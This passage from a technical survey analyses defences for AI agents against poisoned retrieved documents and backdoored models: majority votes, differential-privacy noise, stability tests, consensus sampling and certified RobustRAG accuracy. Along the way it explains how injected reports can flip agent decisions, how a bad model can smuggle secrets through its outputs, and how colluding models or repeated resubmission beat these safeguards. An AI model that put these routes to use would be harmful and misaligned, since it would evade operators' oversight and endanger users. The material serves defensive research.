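| 8 | 7–13 | always | 80.5% | 98.3% |

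For five or more rewritten reports, multiplying 9.2% by e^(bε) gives more than 100%, so the limits in those rows come from applying the inequality to the good decision, which is to refuse. Rewriting b reports cannot reduce the probability of refusing below e^(−bε) times its original value. The noisy vote therefore always leaves some chance that the agent refuses, although with eight rewritten reports the guaranteed chance is under 2%.

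For an operator who is confident that the attacker controls at most four reports, the noise only adds errors. Even a 20 to 0 vote would come out wrong 1.2% of the time. The error rate falls quickly as the panel grows, because the noise stays the same size. With 200 instances split 150 to 50, the noise would reverse the result less than once in a billion times. A larger ε also reduces errors, so at ε = 2 the 15 to 5 vote comes out wrong only about once in 7,000 times, but each rewritten report may then multiply the error probability by up to 7.4.

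Past the margin, the noisy vote does better. An attacker with six reports fails 38% of the time instead of never. This helps somewhat when an agent makes many small decisions and the operator cares about the average, as in sorting support tickets. It helps much less with a single large payment, where the chance of fraud is still 62%.

The noise also makes the outcome unpredictable. An attacker who knows the documents and the model can compute how many reports would reverse a plain vote, and wait until they control that many. With noise they can't be sure of success, which may deter someone whom a failed attempt would expose. But if failed attempts have no consequences and the agent draws new noise each time someone resubmits the request, the attacker can keep trying. Ten attempts give a 77% chance of at least one approval with one rewritten report, and a 62% chance with none. An operator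 who uses noise should therefore draw it once for each decision and store the result.

The remaining reason to use these methods is privacy, which they were designed to protect. With a plain vote, an outsider who can watch an agent's decisions might be able to test whether a certain report exists or what it contains. The noise may be worth the errors it causes if the reports are confidential, but a plain vote is the better choice for 20 reports if the operator only wants to resist manipulation.

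Noise can also have little effect on accuracy because the majority vote was unreliable to begin with. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) scales the noise to how much an ensemble of models disagrees about the next token. Tightening the privacy setting by many orders of magnitude left accuracy between 42.4% and 42.9%, compared with 43.9% for a model trained without privacy. When the ensemble disagreed and at least one member had the right token, the majority was right only 52% of the time, so replacing its choice with a random member's did little damage. Noise could reduce accuracy more for a panel whose majority is usually right when it splits 15 to 5. The paper's guarantee, PAC privacy, also averages over randomly drawn data, so it does not bound the influence of a document written by an attacker.

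### Acting only on stable decisions

An operator might prefer an agent that abstains to one that sometimes approves payments by chance. Smith and Thakurta introduced a test for this in 2013, called distance to instability. Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability*, corrected its proof and applied it to votes over disjoint subsets. For a panel of instances, it works as follows:

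1. Find the winner, and count how many votes could change without changing it.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to that number.
3. If the result is above ln(1/δ)/ε, release the winner. Otherwise abstain.

The released answer has no noise added, but the procedure is still differentially private. Two sets of documents that differ in one document may give the same winner or different winners. If the winner is the same, only the count from step 1 can differ, by at most one, and the noise masks that difference. If the winners are different, a single change is enough to change the winner in either set, so the count is zero in both. The test then passes only if the noise alone exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε, which happens with probability at most δ.

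At ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, the threshold is 27.6 changed votes. A rewritten report can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, so the distance is about half the lead and the winner needs a lead of roughly 55. Bassily and colleagues' pseudocode uses the lead minus one as the distance, which would be right if a change could only add or remove a vote.

With twenty instances, the agent would in practice always abstain. Even a unanimous vote survives only nine changes, and the noise would lift that number above the threshold about once in 22,000 times. If instances split three to one, as in the 15 to 5 vote, it would take about 110 of them to reach a lead of 55, and even then the test would pass only about half the time. The theorem on when the test releases an answer requires a lead of about 67 to guarantee a release 95% of the time.

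With enough instances, the test protects well against false approvals. If the clean documents favour refusal, however narrowly, the test never releases "approve" on them, so the multiplied term in the bound is zero and only the δ term remains. At these settings, an attacker who poisons ten documents can get an approval at most about 0.02% of the time. The other attempts end in refusal or abstention, which is acceptable for a payment that can wait.

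The plain check on the observed margin needs a lead of only nine votes for b = 4, compared with 55 for the noisy test, and it works with 20 instances. In return for the much larger lead, the noisy test doesn't require choosing b and hides how close the vote was.

Both checks let an attacker force the agent to abstain, because a few poisoned reports can shrink the lead enough to fail the check. With a fixed cutoff, one report can do this if the lead barely clears the cutoff. Noise makes the change gradual, since one document can raise the probability of abstaining to at most e^ε times its previous value, plus a small amount. An attacker who only wants to block honest payments may still succeed.

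Subsample-and-aggregate itself requires many instances. Brown, Linder and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* that many standard uses need at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε subsets, each large enough to give a useful answer on its own. At the settings above, that is about 28 subsets, ignoring constant factors. If an answer takes four reports, the agent needs about 112 relevant reports, and few searches return that many.

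Other researchers have shown that the number of documents can fall from four times 28 to roughly 28 plus the four needed for an answer, but their method evaluates so many overlapping subsets that it would take an astronomical number of model runs. Brown and colleagues found a method between these two, in which using t times fewer documents multiplies the number of runs by a factor exponential in t, and they proved that this tradeoff is essentially the best possible. Their result covers only quantities that never decrease when someone adds data, so it doesn't apply to a payment decision, where a new report can turn an approval into a refusal as easily as the reverse.

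### Many decisions from the same documents

An agent usually uses the same documents more than once, and under differential privacy the privacy losses add up. If each of T decisions has a guarantee of ε and δ, the T decisions together have a guarantee of Tε and Tδ. Twenty decisions at ε = 0.5 therefore have a combined ε of 10, and one poisoned document may then multiply the probability of a particular sequence of decisions by up to about 22,000.

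If the questions are fixed in advance, each decision on its own still has a factor of at most 1.65. The sum matters when later questions depend on earlier answers, as they usually do for agents. A document that influences the first step can change what the agent asks in the second, and by the twentieth step only the combined bound applies. A plain vote's guarantee does not weaken over successive steps if every vote in the chain has a margin above 2b. The first decision stays the same, so the agent asks the same second question, and so on to the end.

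Long answers have the same problem as long chains. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, prove that an agent's ε adds up token by token, so a message of 100 tokens at 0.5 each has a total ε of 50. They analyse an agent that reads everything in one context and draws its tokens at random from the model's probabilities. If one record can shift the model's raw score for any token by at most Δ, and the temperature (which controls how random the choice is) is T, then each token adds at most 2Δ/T to ε. This bound depends on the assumed Δ, and a successful injection shifts the scores a great deal. Splitting the documents and capping each instance's contribution enforces a limit on each document's influence, whereas Yang and Zhu have to assume one.

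More careful accounting doesn't help much. Zhang reports that the tightest general formula reduces the total ε for 100 answers from 100 to about 83.5 when each answer has ε = 1, but only from 200 to 199.6 when each has ε = 2. Most private RAG systems use even larger values of ε.

Bassily and colleagues proposed an algorithm that counts only unstable questions against the privacy budget. It answers any number of questions on which the subsets clearly agree and stops after a set number of unstable ones. The required agreement grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but the constants are large. For 100 questions with one unstable question allowed, at ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, their formula requires about 20,500 subsets. Constants in such proofs tend to be loose, but even a tenth as many subsets would mean about 2,000 model runs per question.

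*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own privacy budget. A question uses up some of a document's budget only if it retrieves that document, and the system stops using the document once its budget is gone. When privacy loss was simply added up over 100 questions, useful answers required a total ε above 1,000. With separate budgets, the system beat a model without documents in most tests at a total ε of about 10.

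In their main experiments, each document could serve only one question. This works for unrelated trivia questions, where most documents are relevant to only one or two, but it would work badly for supplier reports that bear on every payment. Zhang, who also worked on *Private-RAG*, calculates that a document needed for a quarter of all questions has an even chance of being retired after fewer than three questions. Retiring documents might also let an attacker ask questions until the honest reports are used up, then add a poisoned one with a fresh budget. The guarantee would still hold, but little honest evidence would remain to outvote the poisoned report.

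When a question is repeated, the system can return its stored answer without using more of the privacy budget, because reusing a private output never weakens the guarantee. For the same reason, an operator can use the whole budget once to create an artificial copy of the document collection, then answer every later question from that copy. Zhang describes one such system, DP-SynRAG, with ε = 10 and δ = 0.001. Its proof covers adding or removing a document, and extending it to rewriting a document by the general conversion gives δ = 22. Since a δ of 1 or more guarantees nothing, the converted bound does not limit the influence of an attacker who rewrites documents.

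### How accurate private systems are

The clearest measurements of how much the noise degrades results come from in-context learning, where a model learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) gave each example its own run of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and combined the runs at ε = 4. It compared a noisy vote with a method that limits the instances' log-probabilities to a fixed range and then adds them up for each answer. The limits are essential for resisting an attacker, because without them one instance could rule out an answer by giving it a probability near zero.

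| Task | Examples, one per run | No examples | Noisy vote | Noisy sum of log-probabilities | All in one prompt, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 8 | 65.4% | 65.5% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| News topics | 25 | 65.4% | 85.3% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Types of entity | 8 | 71.2% | 46.3% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| Types of entity | 25 | 71.2% | 85.7% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| Types of question | 8 | 68.4% | 52.4% | 78.9% | 80.5% |
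| Types of question | 25 | 68.4% | 76.7% | 78.8% | 81.0% |

With eight instances, the noisy vote did much worse than a model without any examples on two of the three tasks, and no better on the third. With 25 instances, it nearly caught up. Summing the instances' log-probabilities works with fewer instances because the sum reflects how confident each instance is, whereas a vote counts a 51% preference the same as a 99% one.

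An experiment with images measured the accuracy lost to noise separately from the accuracy lost to isolation. The model had to learn made-up names for objects from 20 examples. It was right 89.8% of the time with all the examples in one prompt, 82.6% with isolated runs and a plain vote, and 69.8% with a noisy vote at ε = 1. With eight examples, the three figures were 89.1%, 80.7% and 39.4%. Most of the loss came from the noise, which an operator who does not need privacy can leave out.

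Private RAG has been harder to make work, because answers are longer and few documents are relevant to any question. According to Zhang, an early system by Koga and colleagues uses its privacy budget only on tokens where the documents would change what the model writes, but it still outperforms a model without documents mostly when ε is 10 or more per answer. The system assigns retrieved documents to groups at random, so adding a document does not shift the others between groups, whereas in RobustRAG it does.

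*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same procedure as RobustRAG's keyword method, with 80 documents in separate runs. It replaces RobustRAG's fixed threshold with a noisy stability test, which releases the top words only if there is a clear gap between the last word on the list and the next one. If the test fails, the model answers from memory.

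The experiments measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the words of an answer match the reference. On real search questions, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 21.7 without documents, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. On trivia questions, its score rose from 55.1 to 56.9 at ε = 5. These are small gains for 80 extra model runs. At ε = 1, the test failed so often on the search questions that the documents did not help or made the answers worse. Larger models made better use of the keywords, and at ε = 3 a model with 32 billion parameters came close to ordinary RAG. The experiments used only 100 questions from each dataset, and the models were small, so current models might lose less.

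These settings place only weak limits on an attacker. At ε = 4, they allow one poisoned document to multiply the probability of the attacker's chosen answer by up to 55, and at ε = 8 by almost 3,000. The systems may resist poisoning far better than that, since one vote in 80 rarely changes the outcome, but the margin rule already explains such resistance without any noise.

### Whether anyone has tested them against injection

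All these systems were built and tested to keep documents secret. Tang and colleagues assume an adversary who can send questions and read answers but cannot access the documents. The usual test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a certain document is in the collection. Zhang compares two such tests of private RAG at ε = 10. The attackers scored between 0.45 and 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, against 0.61 to 0.66 for unprotected systems. The guarantee at ε = 10 would have allowed a score of 0.99995, so it cannot explain why the attackers did so poorly.

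*ContextLeak* (2025) comes closer to an attack on the decision. Its auditors plant one distinctive example among the private ones and try to tell from the vote counts whether it is there. A poisoner also plants text, and the shift in the votes directly measures the example's influence. But the auditors try only to detect the example, not to make the system give a wrong answer.

The only published injection test in this line of work appears to be in an appendix to *DP-Fusion* (2025). That system runs a model twice, with and without a suspect passage, and blends the two sets of next-token probabilities so that the passage can shift the result by at most a set amount. The test hid harmful instructions in one of several retrieved passages and gave the passages to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. None of the attacks worked at the strict settings.

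This supports the idea that limiting a passage's effect on the output also limits an injection. However, the experimenters told the system which passage was poisoned, and that information was used to build the safe version of the prompt. An agent with 20 reports is not told which one to leave out, and a vote over isolated runs is meant for that situation. No comparable injection test of a noisy vote or a stability test seems to exist, so the case for using them against injection rests on the mathematics.

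## What can be proved when some of the models are bad

Votes and noise limit what a bad document can do only if an instance with clean documents works as intended. That condition fails if the model itself is bad, whether because someone planted a backdoor during training so that a certain phrase makes it misbehave, or because training gave it goals its developers did not intend. An operator worried about this can run several different models and combine their outputs. However, a plain vote cannot choose between long outputs, because two models that work as intended will almost never write the same 200-line program.

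Checking the output may not help either. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) builds on earlier proofs that a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking text or image so well that no practical test can find it. Security holes in code can be just as hard to find. The paper's method therefore compares how probable an output is under each model, without examining what the output contains. An image with a hidden credit card number may look normal, but it is far more probable under the model that hid the number than under the others.

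### Why a random choice fails and a median does not

Suppose an operator has m models, and let U be the set of all unsafe outputs. Nobody needs to be able to list U or recognise its members. For a given prompt, model i produces output y with probability pᵢ(y), and its risk pᵢ(U) is the probability that its output is unsafe.

The simplest way to combine the models is to pick one at random and use its answer. The risk is then the average of the models' risks, so one bad model can dominate it. If two of three models have a risk of one in a million and the third is always unsafe, the combined risk is about one in three. Even with 99 safe models and one that is always unsafe, the combined risk is still 1%.

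A median is much less affected by a bad minority of models. This method takes the median of the m probabilities for each possible output, then rescales the medians to add up to 1. If one model of three gives an unsafe output a probability of 1 and the other two give it almost zero, the median is almost zero.

The proof takes two steps. If more than half of the models are safe, the median for any output lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it. The medians of all unsafe outputs therefore add up to at most the sum of the safe models' risks. Rescaling divides this by the total of all the medians, which is at least the safe models' overlap:

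Δ = Σ_y min pᵢ(y), with the minimum taken over the safe models

The overlap is 1 if the safe models have identical distributions, and 0 if there is no output that all of them can produce. If there are two safe models, each with a risk of one in a million, and their overlap is 0.6, the median's risk is at most 3.3 in a million.

Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median, because there are so many possible outputs. The limit also depends on how much the safe models overlap, and the operator does not know which models are safe.

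The idea of keeping only what models have in common comes from work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data in two, so that each protected work was in only one half, and trained a model on each half. They then took the lower of the two probabilities for every output and rescaled the results to sum to one. Suppose each model recites a different memorised text half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The combined model never recites either text, because the model that was not trained on it gives it zero probability. Copyright protection does not require a defence against models that are malicious or misreport their probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues extended the idea to such models.

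### Consensus sampling

The operator chooses two numbers. The first is s, which here is the number of models assumed to be safe, and the second is R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt works as follows:

1. Pick one of the m models at random and let it write a complete answer y.
2. Compute the probability of y under every model, and sort these m probabilities.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all m.
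4. If y fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

With three models and s = 2, if the models give a candidate probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the program accepts it with probability 0.025/0.03, or 83%. If a bad model gives its own output a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it one in a billion, the program accepts it less than once in 100 million tries.

Kalai and colleagues call a method R-robust if its risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, for every possible set of unsafe outputs. The proof that consensus sampling has this property is short. Let f(y) be the average of all m probabilities and g(y) the average of the s lowest. An attempt draws y with probability f(y) and then accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability exactly g(y). Over at most R attempts, the probability of returning y is at most R·g(y). The average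 of the s lowest values cannot exceed the average over any particular s models, including the safe ones. Adding this up over all the outputs in U gives

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models)

A bad model can change g(y) only by giving y a low probability, which makes y less likely to be accepted. The proof does not require that most of the models are safe or that we know which ones are.

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which is the probability that one attempt succeeds. The program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Suppose two of three models are safe, each with a one-in-a-million risk of an unsafe output, R is 10 and Z is 0.3. By the theorem, the program's risk is at most one in 100,000, and it abstains about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Choosing a model at random could give an unsafe output a third of the time.

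The factor R is cautious, because the program stops at the first success. If Z is known, the exact factor is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which never exceeds 1/Z:

| Attempts (R) | Abstains | Risk limit from the theorem, per million | Risk limit if Z = 0.3, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 34% | 3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 20 | 3.3 |

Allowing more attempts therefore reduces safety only slightly when Z is large. The exact factor is also the average number of attempts, so at R = 10 the program writes 3.2 answers on average and scores each one under all three models.

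Z depends on the safe models' overlap. In the three-model example, the bad model can make abstention most likely by giving zero probability to everything the safe models might write. The two lowest values for any such output are then zero and the lower of the two safe probabilities, so Z is at least half the overlap. Guaranteeing a Z of 0.3 therefore requires an overlap of 0.6. With an overlap of 0.2, Z could be as low as 0.1, and ten attempts would then end in abstention 35% of the time. If at least half of the models are bad, they can set enough of the lowest values to zero to make the program always abstain, which would preserve the safety guarantee but make the system useless.

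For yes-or-no decisions, consensus sampling has little advantage over a majority vote. Suppose two safe models wrongly approve a payment 1% and 2% of the time, and a bad model always approves it. Consensus sampling and a majority vote over one sampled answer from each model would both approve the payment about 3% of the time. Multiplying the safe models' error rates by two or ten is tolerable only if those errors are very rare. Kalai and colleagues therefore aim the method at deliberate sabotage, such as planted security holes, which a safe model should almost never produce by accident.

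### How much a bad model can smuggle out

A bad model might also use its answers to leak a secret to someone who knows how to decode them. Consensus sampling limits this too. Kalai and colleagues proved that its output has the same distribution as if R candidates had been drawn from the safe models alone, and someone who knew the bad models' probabilities had then picked one or abstained. That person has R + 1 options, so their choice can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

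At R = 10, this limit is about 3.5 bits per response. A 20-digit card number takes 67 bits, so a bad model would need at least 20 responses to leak one. The limit is strong for a single answer but weak for an agent, because over 1,000 messages it adds up to about 3,460 bits, enough for several passwords. The limit on the risk of unsafe outputs also grows, from one in 100,000 for a single response to 10% over 10,000 responses.

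### How much models overlap in practice

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. They used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Two sources ran the model normally, and a third hid a fictitious card number in each image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 altered images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an altered image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

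The test mainly confirms the arithmetic. Both safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was 1, and the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The measured rates were close to these, given how few prompts were used. The third source was also easy to catch, because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image zero. In a second, synthetic test with strings of 64 random bits, the method suppressed long hidden messages much more strongly than short ones. A one-bit secret appears by chance in half of all honest outputs, so the method can do little to suppress it.

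Separately trained language models are a much harder case. Vyas and colleagues trained two small ones on different parts of the same web text and compared their predictions token by token. Their figures imply that the models shared roughly 80% to 85% of their probability at a typical token. If the overlap shrank by that factor at every token, it would be below one in a million for a 100-token answer, and so would Z. The overlap may be higher in real text, because a model tends to continue in the style of the answer so far, even if the other model would have preferred that style. But Kalai and colleagues accept that even harmless models may overlap very little on long answers, and call this a crucial limitation.

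*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) tested consensus sampling on panels of four differently fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. All four had learned to label short requests by intent, and between one and three had also learned to give harmful medical advice. With s = 1 and up to 20 attempts, consensus sampling returned about 90% of the intent labels but only one or two of 80 medical answers. At this setting, acceptance depends on the lowest probability any model assigns to an answer, so any one model can block it.

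With three good models and s = 3, consensus sampling returned 78 of the 80 medical answers, and only one was harmful, whereas the bad model on its own gave harmful advice 49% of the time. However, the three good models had trained on the same medical answers and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably overlapped far more than models from separate developers would. In another test, Narang and colleagues taught one model to begin every answer with "Eagle:" and another to begin with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on every request, because the opening word alone made each model's answers nearly impossible for the other to produce.

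Their own method compares the models at every token. It keeps a change from the original Qwen model only if all the fine-tuned models moved in the same direction, and otherwise uses the original's probability. It answered every request, and only three or four of 80 medical answers were harmful, even when three of the four models were bad. The method depends on the original model being safe, and it loses the R-robustness guarantee. Rescaling at each token loosens the limit, and over 100 tokens the combined factor can reach the millions.

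Setting s too high is dangerous with any of these methods. Narang and colleagues also tried a rule that requires three of the four models to support a token. Under this rule, harmful answers rose from 1 of 80 with one bad model to 13 of 80 with two and 36 of 80 with three.

Consensus sampling also needs the probability of a complete answer under every model, including answers that another model wrote. Many commercial services do not provide this. Narang and colleagues could get only the five most likely next tokens from one OpenAI model and up to 20 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and they had to turn off Kimi's reasoning. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many of these to compute.

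### Removing abstention

An agent that often declines to answer is not much use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that always answers. It runs the same R attempts but stores the rejected candidates. If all the attempts fail, it selects up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, adds up the m − s highest model probabilities for each, and returns the candidate with the largest total.

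The paper claims that the risk stays below m times the average risk of the safe models, plus a negligible amount. This cannot hold when Z is less than 1/m, unless the "negligible" amount is large, because Kalai and colleagues had already proved that no rule that always answers can guarantee a factor below 1/Z. If three models have no outputs in common, only one model supports any given answer, and the probabilities don't show whether that model is the bad one.

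That amount is (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. The proof treats it as negligible because R can grow, but also requires R to be no larger than the number of models. With Z = 0.3 and ten attempts, the final step runs 2.8% of the time, so that step could add almost 3,000 times the risk that the original theorem allows. Reducing the added amount below one in 100,000 would take 33 attempts, and therefore at least 33 models. With that many attempts, ordinary consensus sampling would abstain less than once in 100,000 requests, so the final step would have almost no abstentions to remove.

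With few attempts, the final step can favour the attacker. In the three-model example with two attempts, if the bad model always writes the same unsafe output, the method returns that output 36% of the time, slightly more often than picking a model at random would. When both attempts fail, the method keeps both candidates and returns the one with the highest probability under any single model. The bad model gives its own output a probability of 1, so the method returns that output whenever it is one of the two. More attempts help because candidates supported by more than one model then displace the unsafe output.

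The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* look much better for the new method, with a "safe rate" of 83% against 20%. This rate is the share of requests that end with an answer from a safe model, so every abstention counts as a failure. The published averages also show how often the answer came from a bad model:

| Setting | Method | From a safe model | No answer | From a bad model |
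|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad minority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Bad minority | Reliable version | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Bad minority, colluding | Consensus sampling | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Bad minority, colluding | Reliable version | 68% | 0% | 32% |

The reliable version returned about twice as many answers from bad models. Among the answers each method gave, however, the reliable version had a smaller share from bad models (17% against 28%, and 32% against 91% with collusion). Neither comparison measures harm, because a bad model can write a harmless answer that the safe models would also have written, and the original theorem allows that. The bad models were also simulated by altering the safe models' probabilities. For a payment that can wait, abstaining is still better.

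### Whether runs of one model count as separate models

Running one model several times is much easier than finding several trustworthy models. But consensus sampling has no effect if every run has the same prompt, because every run then gives a candidate the same probability. The program always accepts the first candidate and returns the model's usual answer. If the model has a backdoor, every copy has it, so none of the runs is safe.

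Runs with different contexts can count as separate models when the danger comes from the context. The theorem requires only m probability distributions, at least s of which have low risk, whether they differ in training or in prompts. If 20 isolated instances each read one supplier report, and at most four of the reports are poisoned, s would be 16. One instance could then write a justification for a payment, and the program could compute the probability of that justification under the other 19.

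Scoring a hijacked instance's answer in this way would not spread the injection, because the score is the probability that an instance would have written that answer from its own report, and the attacker cannot change that probability without changing the report. But instances that have not read a particular report will assign a very low probability to an answer that mentions a detail from it, so the approach suits short decisions better than detailed explanations.

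Narang and colleagues tried something similar with their token-by-token method. They ran one model under two system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). Both prompts asked for a joke at the end, but each mentioned a different favourite animal. Each prompt alone made GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct name one of the animals 64 to 75 percentage points more often. Combining the two runs cut this increase to 2.3 points and kept the joke in 95% of completed answers. With Kimi K2.6, the increase fell from between 34 and 41 points to 1.5. The test shows that copies of one model can cancel out something that only one of their prompts contains, although a mild preference for an animal is a much weaker influence than an injection written by an attacker.

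Models from different developers are less likely to share a backdoor, but their outputs also overlap less. Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final text, so that all the candidates have a similar style. They have not tested this.

Models from different developers do not necessarily have different weaknesses either. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that when four models from different families agreed unanimously on difficult science questions, they were right only 77% of the time. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than m − s models, whereas a jailbreak, a prompt that talks a model out of its safety rules, often works on many models at once. Prompt injections can also work on many models at once, so an operator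 who fears both bad documents and bad models has to separate the documents as well as vary the models.

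## Certified accuracy on real questions and its cost

Separating the documents protects an agent only when enough of them support the right answer, and finding out how often they do requires tests on real questions. The most complete certified results come from Xiang and colleagues, who tested RobustRAG with Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model could achieve.

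The evaluation used four sets of questions. Two came from RealtimeQA, a collection of quiz questions about recent news, one with answer choices and one without. The third came from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google, and the fourth asked for short biographies. The biography set had 50 questions, and the others had 100 each. Google Search supplied ten passages per question, and each instance read one. The attacker could inject one more passage with any content at any rank.

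| Task | Model | No documents | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice | Mistral-7B | 9% | 81% | 71% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 21% | 78% | 69% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 8% | 76% | 70% |
| News, short answers | Mistral-7B | 8% | 71% | 38% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 2% | 64% | 34% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 2% | 56% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 30% | 61% | 26% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 10% | 56% | 31% |
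| | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 54% | 37% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | Mistral-7B | 59 | 65 | 47 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 20 | 62 | 46 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 13 | 59 | 24 |

The multiple-choice rows use a plain vote and the others use the keyword method. A certified accuracy of 71% means that on 71 of the 100 questions, no single injected passage could make the system answer wrongly. Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero. Adding up next-token probabilities instead of keywords certified 31% to 37% of the short answers on news and 29% to 36% of Natural Questions. With 100 questions per set, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so small differences between models or methods could be due to chance.

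A model that reads no documents cannot be poisoned by them, so its ordinary accuracy is also its certified accuracy. On Natural Questions, Mistral answered 30% of the questions correctly without documents, slightly more than the certified accuracy of either version of RobustRAG with Mistral. On biographies, Mistral scored 59 without documents, while its best certified score with RobustRAG was 51. RobustRAG was still far more accurate on Natural Questions when there was no attack, but someone who cared only about the guarantee would have done as well without search. In the other rows, the certified result is well above the model's score without documents.

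### Why free text is harder to certify

Mistral's vote could certify 88% of the multiple-choice questions it answered correctly without an attack (71 of 81). On questions without answer choices, the keyword method could certify only 54% (38 of 71). Both sets of questions come from RealtimeQA, so the form of the answer probably explains most of the difference.

On multiple-choice questions, the right choice needs a lead of only two votes among the nine passages that the attacker cannot push out. A lead is not enough on open-ended questions, because the keyword method gives the model an alphabetical list of the words that passed the threshold, without their counts. A name that appeared in seven answers is listed the same way as a name that appeared in two.

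Suppose eight honest instances are asked who won a tennis final. Seven name the winner, and one mistakenly names the losing finalist. With a ninth, malicious answer, the threshold is 1.8 mentions, so the attacker can put the loser on the list by naming her once, which brings her total to two. The model then has to choose between the two finalists without any documents. The certificate holds only if the model chooses correctly for every list the attacker could cause.

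The probability method has more trouble with phrasing. Instances that begin their answers with "Everest", "Mount Everest" and "The highest" agree, but they split their probability three ways on the first token. If any token in a short answer lacks a large enough gap, the certified score of the whole answer is zero. If each token had an independent 90% chance of a large enough gap, the chance that all five tokens in a five-token answer had one would be 59%.

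A question can fail certification even if no attack on it would succeed. When Xiang and colleagues ran actual attacks on the short news questions, Mistral with keywords still got 72% right. Its accuracy under the strongest possible attack is unknown, but lies between 38% and 72%.

### More poisoned passages

With three injected passages out of ten, the seven votes from clean passages have to produce a lead of at least four. With five injected, the five clean votes would need a lead of six, which is impossible, so certified accuracy is zero. Voting with Mistral still certified more than half of the multiple-choice questions against three injected passages, which suggests that search results about recent news contain much of the same information. Retrieving more passages also improved the certified results, but the gains were smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked pages added less relevant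 information.

Certified accuracy is lower when the attacker can rewrite passages, which is the stronger attack. Against one rewritten passage, Mistral's certified accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on multiple choice. With the keyword method, it fell from 38% to 28% on short news answers and from 26% to 20% on Natural Questions. The probability method lost more, falling from 37% to 23% on short news answers and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions.

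### Accuracy when nobody attacks

In the original tests, the small models lost little accuracy on questions with short answers. Llama-2 scored 78% on multiple choice, versus 79% with ordinary RAG, and Mistral with keywords scored 71% on short news answers, versus 69%. GPT-3.5 lost 9 points on short news answers and 4 to 5 points on the other two sets of questions.

Later tests by other teams mostly found larger losses. Shen and colleagues ran the keyword method on GPT-4o-mini, and accuracy fell from 77% to 71% on RealtimeQA and from 67% to 60% on Natural Questions. With Mistral, it fell by 8 and 10 points respectively. Quan and colleagues measured losses of 6 to 11 points on Natural Questions with three small models. On MS-MARCO, another set of search questions, the results ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 5.

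Giving each instance more passages can recover some of the lost accuracy. On short-answer news questions, the probability method lowered Mistral's accuracy by 7 points when each instance read one passage, but did not lower it when each read three. However, ten passages split into groups of three make only four groups, so the certificate can cover at most one injected passage.

Reading documents separately can also raise accuracy, because some models do worse with many documents in one context. In *To Isolate or to Score?*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) had small models answer trivia questions from five documents separately, then combined the answers by vote. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30% with all the documents in one context to 80% with separate reading, even when the program picked the five at random. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which already handled a shared context well, changed by less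 than a point. Llama's 30% looks unusually low, because the same model got 76% to 86% in Quan and colleagues' tests on three other sets of questions with ten passages in one context. Something in the prompt or the search may have caused part of the low score.

Scores drop most on longer answers. With ordinary RAG, Mistral's biographies scored 78, 19 points more than when the model wrote them from memory. The keyword method kept only 5 of those 19 points. The probability method kept 12 points with a threshold of 1 and 4 points with a threshold of 4. With the higher threshold, more of the text came from the model's memory, but the certified score rose from about 46 to 51.

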